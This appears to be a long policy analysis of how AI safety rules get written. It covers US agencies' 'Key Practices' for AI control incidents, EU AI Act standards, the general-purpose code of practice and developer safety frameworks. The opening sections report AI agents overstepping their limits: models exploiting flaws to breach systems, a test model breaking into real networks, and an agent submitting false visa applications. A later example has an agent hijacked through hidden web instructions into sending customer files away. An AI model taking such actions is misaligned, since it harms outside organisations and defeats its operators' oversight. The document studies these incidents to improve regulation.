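| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

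The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but said the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Under the first practice, a developer should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to a list of approved addresses where possible, and be able to stop it quickly. The developer should also expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies also called for outside auditors and, as Johnson reports, for executives to be informed of the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

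The first practice is closer to a performance rule than a specification rule. None of its ten provisions sets a number. Developers should be able to block an agent "rapidly", but a developer that needs an hour and one that needs a second could both claim to meet that standard. A binding rule would have to specify how fast is fast enough.

### What counts as a control incident

The Key Practices define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers implicit policies as well as written ones, and actions that never affect anyone outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies define a near miss as an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

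OpenAI's July breach fits the definition easily. Anthropic's four break-ins are harder to classify, because Claude was in a cybersecurity exercise and had been told that the environment was simulated. A company could argue that it had told the model to attack and had only pointed it at the wrong target by accident. The agencies seem to have anticipated this argument, since a footnote lists an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error as an example of a control incident.

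Whether the visa applications count depends on the meaning of "significant". The same footnote mentions unauthorized interactions with external parties, which describes them well, but Anthropic reported minimal impact, so a developer that took "significant" to mean "harmful" could leave them out. The agencies list incident severity scores as future work, and in practice 2 they ask each organization to set its own criteria and scoring for now. They also say that some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, so a company's own score could determine whether it has to report an incident. Like a bank that estimates its own risk, the company would be tempted to underestimate.

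Excluding attacks also means that a company has to work out why an agent acted before it knows which guidance applies. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's files to a stranger. The agencies treat that action as instructed, since an attacker directed it, so the hijacking is not in itself a control incident. It would be one if the agent had sent the files without any prompting, though the customer's loss would be the same.

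The agencies also described "control incidents" inconsistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) called them significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The Key Practices refer to the operator's controls and do not require outside impact. Under the NSA's wording, an agent that broke through a company's internal safeguards but got no further might not count.

### Tracing the Key Practices

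The text trace described earlier works here if each part of a provision gets its own label, because almost every provision combines old security advice with a detail specific to agents.

| Provision | Older source the agencies cite | Part specific to agents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit access to what the task needs | Cybersecurity Framework, on access permissions | Applies to an agent instead of a person or program | Agency |
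| 1.2 Single-use infrastructure, limited communication between agents | Cybersecurity Framework, on protecting networks | Preventing agents from coordinating | Agency for the first part, unknown for the second |
| 1.3 Tell agents the scope and limits of the task | None | The whole provision | Shared practice |
| 1.4 Block ways for an agent to persist or communicate unseen | Cybersecurity Framework, on risks and networks | Copies of the model's weights, unmonitored use of the model | Agency for the first part, unknown for the second |
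| 1.6 Written policy with planned responses | NIST's incident response guide | Automated enforcement against agents | Agency |
| 2.1 Criteria and severity scores | Cybersecurity Framework and the response guide | Applies to control incidents and near misses | Agency |
| 2.3 A channel for outsiders to report incidents | NIST's incident response guide | Reports about agents | Agency |

Twelve of the first thirteen provisions cite an older document. The two main sources are version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security goals published in 2024, and NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The stages are also based on the Framework, which groups its goals under Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Key Practices combine the first three into "Prepare" and keep the other three. They also make reporting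 a separate stage, whereas the Framework puts communication about an incident under Respond and Recover.

A citation shows where a provision's general idea came from, but the rest of the provision may have come from elsewhere. For example, the Framework's item on network protection is one of the two sources cited for provision 1.4, but copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a danger particular to AI. The label "agency" also needs a qualification, because NIST developed the Framework through public workshops and comment rounds in which many companies took part, although most were not AI developers.

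Provision 1.3, the only one of the thirteen without a citation, uses the phrase "rules of engagement". Security testers have long used the term for the limits a client sets on a simulated attack, and NIST defined it in a 2008 guide to security testing. Anyone with experience with such tests could have supplied the provision.

The definition of a control incident may draw on several earlier ones. A footnote compares it with a 2014 statute's definition of an incident, which CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* also quote. The statutory definition covers threats to information systems and violations of security policies. The agencies distinguish a control incident, which the AI causes, from a cybersecurity incident, which happens to a system or to information. One event can be both.

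Outside government, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That threshold is far higher, and the visa applications would fall well short of it. The word "control" probably comes partly from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has worked since 2023 on "AI control", meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them. None of these earlier definitions uses the wording of the Key Practices, so the Key Practices definition is labeled "agency" for lack of an earlier source.

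### Comparing the text with the incidents

The developers' reports were public well before 16 October, and several of the agencies' provisions closely match the incidents they describe. OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw, and the agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will find such flaws. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and the agencies recommend a monitored gateway and a list of approved addresses. Anthropic found the January break-in only on a second search, and practice 5 covers keeping and analysing evidence.

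These matches are weak evidence of copying, however. Most security engineers would first suggest limiting network access after hearing what happened, and none of the matches is unusual enough to point to copying. It is safer to conclude that the incidents shaped the priorities than that developers wrote the text.

NIST had also asked for advice before the breach was known. Its workshop on 14 May had more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Two sets of slides on NIST's website probably come from it. In one, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advised organizations to prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate without halting production. Provision 1.6 similarly covers planned responses to defined scenarios. In the other, In-Q-Tel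 (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a role-playing exercise for AI incidents, and provision 2.2 recommends drills. But NIST had published a guide to such exercises in 2006, so the provisions did not necessarily come from these presentations.

In-Q-Tel's slides are a closer match. They reproduce a 2021 scheme that separates intentional AI incidents, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone planted in a model), from unintentional ones, including unauthorized decisions. The Key Practices draw nearly the same line when they treat an action caused by a backdoor as instructed. But security specialists commonly separate attacks from accidents, so this similarity too may reflect shared practice.

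NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, 17 days after the Key Practices. The report's areas for future work included evidence collection, information sharing, coordination between developers and others, and new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The Key Practices had already covered much of that. NIST also plans to update its general incident response guide, which will take longer and may replace some of the Key Practices. Japan's AI Safety Institute had reached a similar view of the guide's limits by January 2026. Its *AI-IRS* describes frameworks such as NIST's as inadequate for AI systems whose reasoning people cannot observe and whose abnormal behaviour they cannot control.

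Judged by the four questions used for chemicals, finance and medical devices, the Key Practices look like agency text that draws on shared expertise. Some of the text goes beyond what the industry was doing. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. Johnson reads the agencies' guidance as cautioning against relying on AI alone. A trade association trying to protect current practice would be unlikely to ask for that. Whether the practices will affect outcomes is unknown.

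### What the public record leaves out

OSHA published an explanation of who asked for each change to its process safety rule. No such record was required for the Key Practices, because notice and comment does not apply to voluntary guidance. An agency issuing such guidance need not open a docket, print a preamble or publish earlier drafts. The agencies issued the Key Practices as version 1.0.

Public records do not show who wrote the provisions on model weights or coordination between agents, whether developers read a draft, or what they asked the agencies to remove. Anthropic briefed the White House and the government agencies involved in the October cases during those weeks, and a briefing about an incident can easily turn into a discussion of what the rules should require. The NSA's press release credits unnamed "others" with releasing the guidance, while the document names only three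 authoring agencies.

Anyone can request drafts and emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold records of their internal deliberations and companies' confidential business information, and the NSA can withhold much more. As with EPA's rules, text labeled "agency" may be based on a document that someone gave the agency privately, or there may be no such document.

### The testing framework

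The federal government's plan for testing models before release predates OpenAI's disclosure. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

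The White House invited AI companies to review its framework, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (3 August 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In the air-toxics rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, industry also dominated contacts with EPA before a rule was proposed, but EPA eventually had to publish a text that everyone else could challenge. Here the companies that the framework covers have had an opportunity to review it, and the public has not.

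The government has good reason to keep part of such a framework confidential. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which capabilities worry American officials most. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the testing period, or the consequences of a bad result. Outsiders need those details to judge whether the government treats companies equally, especially when it negotiates releases one at a time. The terms of a negotiated release may exist only in emails between a company and an official, leaving even less text to trace.

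### Which of these texts bind anyone

| Text | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and testing framework | June 2026 onwards | No company, by the order's own terms |
| Memorandum of understanding with developers | By October 2026 | At most the companies that signed it |
| Task force statement on incidents | 9 October | All AI companies, according to the task force, but it cites no law or penalty |
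| Key Practices | 16 October | Nobody |
| NIST drafts on attacks and on uplift | November | Nobody |
| CISA guidance on AI-enabled intrusions | December | Nobody |

None of these texts gives developers a reporting duty that a court could clearly enforce, although California, New York and the EU have their own reporting laws. The export controls that the Commerce Department used in June bind companies, but they are a way to stop a model and set no standard for testing agents.

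The firmest federal duty to report comes from the 2014 statute, which requires civilian federal agencies to notify CISA of security incidents involving their systems. The statute's definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies as well as break-ins, so false visa applications could arguably qualify. If they do, the State Department would have had to report them, but Anthropic, whose model submitted them, had no equivalent duty under that law.

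### Critics, and the case for moving quickly

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed. Practice 8 does cover coordination with affected parties, and provision 2.3 asks developers to set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. But the practices are voluntary advice to developers, so a company whose systems an agent has entered cannot use them to demand logs, a deadline or compensation. The task force went further than the agencies here, telling Anthropic to provide remediation services to the affected organizations and to "any harmed Americans", but it did not explain how a victim could claim them.

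Johnson reports that other critics think Anthropic and OpenAI leave too much of their safety testing to a handful of obscure research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The Key Practices recommend independent external auditors, but this may not settle the matter, because a developer could reasonably regard METR as one already. Incident response firms know how to reconstruct a break-in but may have little experience of working out why a model did something its operator had not asked for, so a developer could hire both kinds of organization.

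Some want Congress to act. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, his testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue that the country needs congressional leadership to strengthen its institutions. His subject is broader than escaped test models, but his argument applies to them because only a statute could give an agency clear power to require reports from every developer and penalize those that do not file.

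The agencies had reasons to choose voluntary guidance. They described the field as fast-evolving and expected new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out the practices, so a specification written in October might have been out of date by spring. An ordinary significant rule can take ten months after drafting, and by then developers would have released several more generations of models. NIST also does not regulate, and the NSA has no general authority over private companies. The NSA did strongly encourage organizations to adopt the guidance, and called it "of the utmost importance" that they prepare for control incidents, especially during testing.

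These are good reasons to publish guidance first, but weaker reasons to stop there. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, seems to have reduced accidents, which hurt the firm itself, but not emissions, which mostly hurt others. An agent that breaks into another company's systems also does most of its direct harm to others. Developers do face bad publicity and government attention when this happens, and several developers disclosed incidents this year without any clear federal duty to do so. But a developer that never looks for escapes has nothing to disclose, and the companies that searched hardest have attracted the most criticism.

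### Drafts still open to change

In December, CISA published further guidance on containing intrusions by attackers who use AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). It complements the Key Practices, which do not cover actions that an attacker directs. Most operators of ordinary networks will find the December guidance more useful, since they are more likely to face a criminal using an agent than a developer's runaway test.

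In November NIST also issued two drafts for public comment. The one that matters more for testing is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published by CAISSI on 24 November. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, such as in carrying out a cyberattack. A typical study compares a group given the model with a group given only ordinary tools. The choice of participants, the time they get and the tools allowed to the comparison group can all change the result. If experts take part, a model may seem to add little because they could already do the task, while novices may gain a lot and still fail. A developer that wanted a reassuring result would prefer some of these choices, so comments on them deserve a close reading if a later rule ties a model's release to its measured uplift.

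The other draft, a NIST (2026) taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, defines terms that later standards may adopt. NIST prepared it from published research, its own experts' work and conversations with outside specialists, and will accept comments until 18 December. Researchers will be able to compare both public drafts with their final versions, which they cannot do for the Key Practices.

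## AI standards and codes drafted before the next incident

The agencies that wrote the Key Practices could build on NIST's existing security guides, which helps explain how they finished so quickly. Whoever writes binding rules after the next AI incident will probably start from existing text too, and which text they use will depend on the kind of incident. If a hiring program wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, officials will look to the technical standards that a European committee is writing for the EU's AI Act. If a model under test breaks into a hospital's network, they are more likely to use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or developers' own published safety policies.

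### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, courts and critical infrastructure. It sets most of these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described this process in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

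1. The Act creates a duty. High-risk systems must, for example, automatically record events while they run.
2. The Commission requests a standard. It sent its AI request in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text in working groups of individual experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law but neither draft nor vote.
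4. The national bodies hold a public enquiry and vote on the draft. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people outside the standards bodies.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Firms that follow the standard then gain the same presumption of compliance as makers of medical devices. Other firms have to show that their own way works.

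The logging duty shows how legislators and a standards committee divide the writing of a rule. Legislators set the retention period in the Act, which requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. But they defined the events to record only by purpose, such as spotting risks and monitoring a system after sale. JTC 21's draft logging standard has to turn those purposes into requirements that engineers can implement. In the example of a rule requiring "complete logs for 180 days", legislators would have chosen the number and the committee would have defined "complete".

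The committee also has to interpret harder terms in the Act, which requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "acceptable". Somebody has to decide how much discrimination by a hiring tool that allows. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, has acknowledged that standards tend to prescribe processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A firm could take every prescribed step to detect bias and still sell a biased product. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing the standards, however, they must include reproducible tests and requirements for the product itself. When officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail.

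### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, compiled one from LinkedIn profiles and other public material for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society groups.

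The Commission has given two different accounts of the experts' makeup. In January 2025 it told the group that industry was still the majority, and defended this as a natural feature of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman about a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

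The difference may come partly from how each count treats consultants. The Observatory grouped them with industry because they do not have to declare who pays them. If the questionnaire counted many of them as independents, both results could be roughly right. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group would cut the Observatory's figure from 55% to 38%. The Observatory also found at most about 70% of the members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. Its count may overstate industry's share, because people with services to sell have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. Outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the questionnaire's results.

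Head counts are an imperfect guide to influence. National delegations vote, and a multinational can join the national committee of every country where it has an office. The Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed. One expert described watching people from seven countries voice similar opinions before realising that "they all have the same line manager". An officer of one national committee estimated that twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards.

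Groups outside big industry hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. Neither they nor the consumers' organisation can vote. The EU pays the trade unions an average of €366,000 a year for all their standards work, and the consumers' organisation €1.37 million.

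*Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also reports an imbalance of participation and influence on the committees. The finding carries extra weight because it comes from people with ties to the industry. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

### What a text trace can recover

The secrecy extends to the drafting. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting and cites the standards bodies' code of conduct, which the chair reminds participants of at the start of each meeting. Under that code, participants agree not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. When the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The committee's platform records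 only which national body appointed each person.

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether this requirement also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that it does not, because a draft has no legal effect and releasing it would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

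Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked for more openness. For now, a researcher can compare a finished European AI standard with the enquiry draft, but can't find out which company or union asked for a clause. OSHA's 1992 preamble gave that information for most of the process safety rule.

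### An international standard that the Commission turned down

JTC 21 drew on existing international standards. Its progress chart, published in autumn 2024, showed that more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ones from ISO and the IEC. People who know both committees told the Observatory that large technology companies dominate the international committee even more than they dominate JTC 21.

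ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the international committee SC 42 on how organisations should manage AI, was edited by a Microsoft employee. An expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21, the European committee drafting standards for the EU AI Act, said that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for the Act's quality management duty. The difficulty was that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company sold software that ranked disabled job applicants too low, it could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the extra sales under the standard's definition, whereas the harm to applicants would count under the Act even if nobody sued.

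The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line, keep what fitted the Act and replace the rest with new text. According to the Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC adopted the result, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

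Industry contributed expertise to this standard, and a public authority, using the Act as a clear benchmark, rejected the part that would have weakened it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did much the same with button batteries. But the rejection delayed the standard by more than a year, and a regulator working to a deadline after an accident may not have that long. ISO/IEC 42001 is still on sale, and a government that wants an AI management standard quickly could adopt it.

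### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry on a draft goes well, the committee skips the usual formal vote and leaves any comments for the next version. A draft could therefore gain legal force before the committee fixes a flaw that a union spotted during the enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

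Most of the work still ran late. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, was due to reach the enquiry stage in February 2025 but did so in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached it the same month, about eight months late. So did the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, including the drafts on bias, datasets, transparency and human oversight.

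The EU then postponed parts of the law to allow for the delay in the standards. Duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start once the standards were available, and no later than those dates. Under that proposal, anyone able to slow the committee could have delayed the law. Some of the people the Observatory interviewed already suspected large companies of welcoming delay, though they offered no proof.

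Even the new dates leave firms little time to prepare. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took 94 days to go from adoption to legal effect, and at that pace the logging standard would take legal effect around 1 September, three months before the first duties apply. Kilian and colleagues estimate that firms need at least 12 months to implement the standards.

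Where standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, as it can for medical devices. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write than a specification, but following it doesn't give a firm the presumption of compliance.

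### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. For these duties, the EU used a code of practice instead of a standard. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies, at least until a harmonised standard exists. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused.

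The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. Most were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out in July 2025.

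Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this, and its later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, accuses large technology firms of fighting "tooth and nail" against rules for the most advanced models. The chairs had good reason to meet developers alone, because few others know which tests a company can run before a release, and developers will not discuss security weaknesses in front of a thousand people. But the chairs could still have published a summary of what each company asked for.

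The code's public drafts show how the text changed, but not who obtained each change. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The March 2025 draft loosened the code by moving discrimination to a list of risks for possible consideration, and digital rights groups protested. The final version partly restores the stricter position by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. But it specifies only four risks that all signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

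Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission has since published the report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), which analyses how to read the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A company that wants to know whether one executive can hold two of the four roles will probably look there first. As with OSHA's memoranda on good engineering practice, the answer may depend on a document that did not go through the code's public drafting process.

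### What developers have already written

The Frontier Model Forum's publications are the nearest AI equivalent to API's recommended practices. They include papers on what a developer's safety framework should contain and how to test models for dangerous abilities. Mueller and Yoo describe the Forum as a small alliance of leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum would have difficulty qualifying as a balanced consensus body under OMB's Circular A-119, but the Circular would still let a US regulator acting quickly cite its papers.

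Individual developers have published frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish one and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

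SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, such as the thresholds for catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The developer must also explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the Forum's papers a possible route into law. Banks also use their own models to estimate risk, but their estimates go into a formula that supervisors wrote. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

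This is still better than an unenforceable promise, and it gives a company a reason to write only what it means to do. But it also rewards a company for promising less. A state could avoid this by setting a minimum, as the Basel Committee eventually did for estimates of default.

Developers have also proposed what federal law should contain. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws in return. The framework the White House set up in June 2026 is also voluntary, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, made it illegal to lie about compliance,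 and exempted smaller companies. Anthropic already published both, so the proposal would have required little change from it while binding its less careful rivals, much as the process safety rule did for the better chemical firms.

Two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the senator behind SB 53 announced amendments that included very similar duties. Both texts followed a June report that recommended more transparency, written by experts whom California's governor had appointed. The timing suggests copying, but without the drafts and emails, it is safest to describe the report as a shared source.

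### Studies of AI firms' influence

Researchers have begun to study the industry's influence on AI policy, though not yet by tracing text. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

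| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the strict rules Stigler described, which shut out rivals. Those who discussed Europe described attempts to change operative text in the AI Act, including a wider exemption for open-source models and a higher computing-power threshold for classifying a model as advanced.

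The numbers measure what experts noticed, not how well each channel works. The prepared list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so nobody could give the lobbyists' account. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation and came close to general agreement only on preventing harm. This makes capture hard to establish by Carpenter and Moss's test, which starts by stating the public interest.

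In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

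The catalogue is useful as a list of things to look for, but it is a limited measure of frequency because journalists report speeches and lawsuits more readily than comments on a draft definition. A company that argues publicly against a rule also fits one of the patterns, whether or not it influences the rule. So by Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 cases are at best evidence of attempted influence. Neither study can show who supplied the wording of any provision.

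### The case for private standards

The industry's presence on these committees is consistent with Mueller and Yoo's concession that private standards are prone to capture. They also accept that these standards have no binding force of their own, but argue that critics compare them with an ideal regulator that does not exist, an error the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy. They argue that private standards do better than real government regulation on expertise, speed, reach across borders and the ability to correct mistakes.

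Their argument about mistakes relies on competition, since users can abandon a bad private standard but not a regulator's bad specification. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but the faster, longer-range Wi-Fi won. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s, web developers frustrated with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force left to set up the World Wide Web Consortium.

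JTC 21's record counts against the claim that private bodies write standards quickly. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and more than five years passed before EN 18286 took effect. Mueller and Yoo could fairly answer that JTC 21 was working to a government's request and legal requirements, while ISO/IEC 42001 was ready before the AI Act had passed. But the Act's requirements were also the reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, so the international committee was faster partly because it had avoided the hardest question, how to meet those requirements.

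Competition between standards also works less well for safety than for networking. A person whose Wi-Fi keeps dropping notices and buys something else, but job applicants whom a program ranks too low do not choose the standard its maker follows, and neither does a company whose systems an escaped AI agent enters. The firms that do choose have reason to prefer the cheaper standard. Mueller and Yoo recognise this possible race to the bottom and rely on well-designed committees and government support to prevent it. Most of the competition ends once a government gives one standard legal force, as the EU does by citing it, because firms then have much less reason to try a rival. The remaining safeguards are the committee's balance and a public reviewer who can refuse the text.

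## Safeguards at each step of the rulemaking

The European Commission was able to turn down ISO/IEC 42001 because EU law gave it a chance to refuse a finished private text. That chance comes after investigators have settled what went wrong, somebody has written a draft, and officials have talked to the firms. Governments have tried safeguards at each of these earlier steps, and others after a rule takes effect. Most have a track record in some industry, but researchers have seldom tested whether they change the result.

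### Investigation

The company involved can investigate an accident fastest because it has the records and the engineers, but it also decides what to publish. A regulator can compel answers, but its own rules or inspections may have contributed to the accident. An independent board has neither conflict of interest, though it depends on the legislature for its powers and money.

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the same 1990 amendments that ordered OSHA to write the process safety rule. The Board's *Legislative Authority* reprints the statute, which lets the Board subpoena witnesses and documents, enter the site of a serious accident, and attach proposed rules to its recommendations. An agency in a hurry could therefore start from a text that industry did not write. The Board cannot fine anyone, and nobody may use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so a company risks less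 by cooperating.

EPA and the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, must answer the Board's recommendations in writing within 180 days and give reasons if they refuse. In practice they can miss the deadline without penalty. On 21 September 2002, the Board asked OSHA to cover more reactive chemicals, and 195 days later OSHA had not replied, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003). ISHN reported that the Board voted in July 2013 to call OSHA's response to seven recommendations unacceptable. One of the seven concerned the storage tank exemption, according to The Pump Handle (2013).

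The Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) states that the Board had closed 902 of its 1,025 recommendations, or 88%. This is not an adoption rate, because the Board also closes a recommendation when the recipient disagrees and more argument looks pointless, according to the definitions in its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. Many of the 1,025 went to companies and trade associations, so the figure is weak evidence about regulators.

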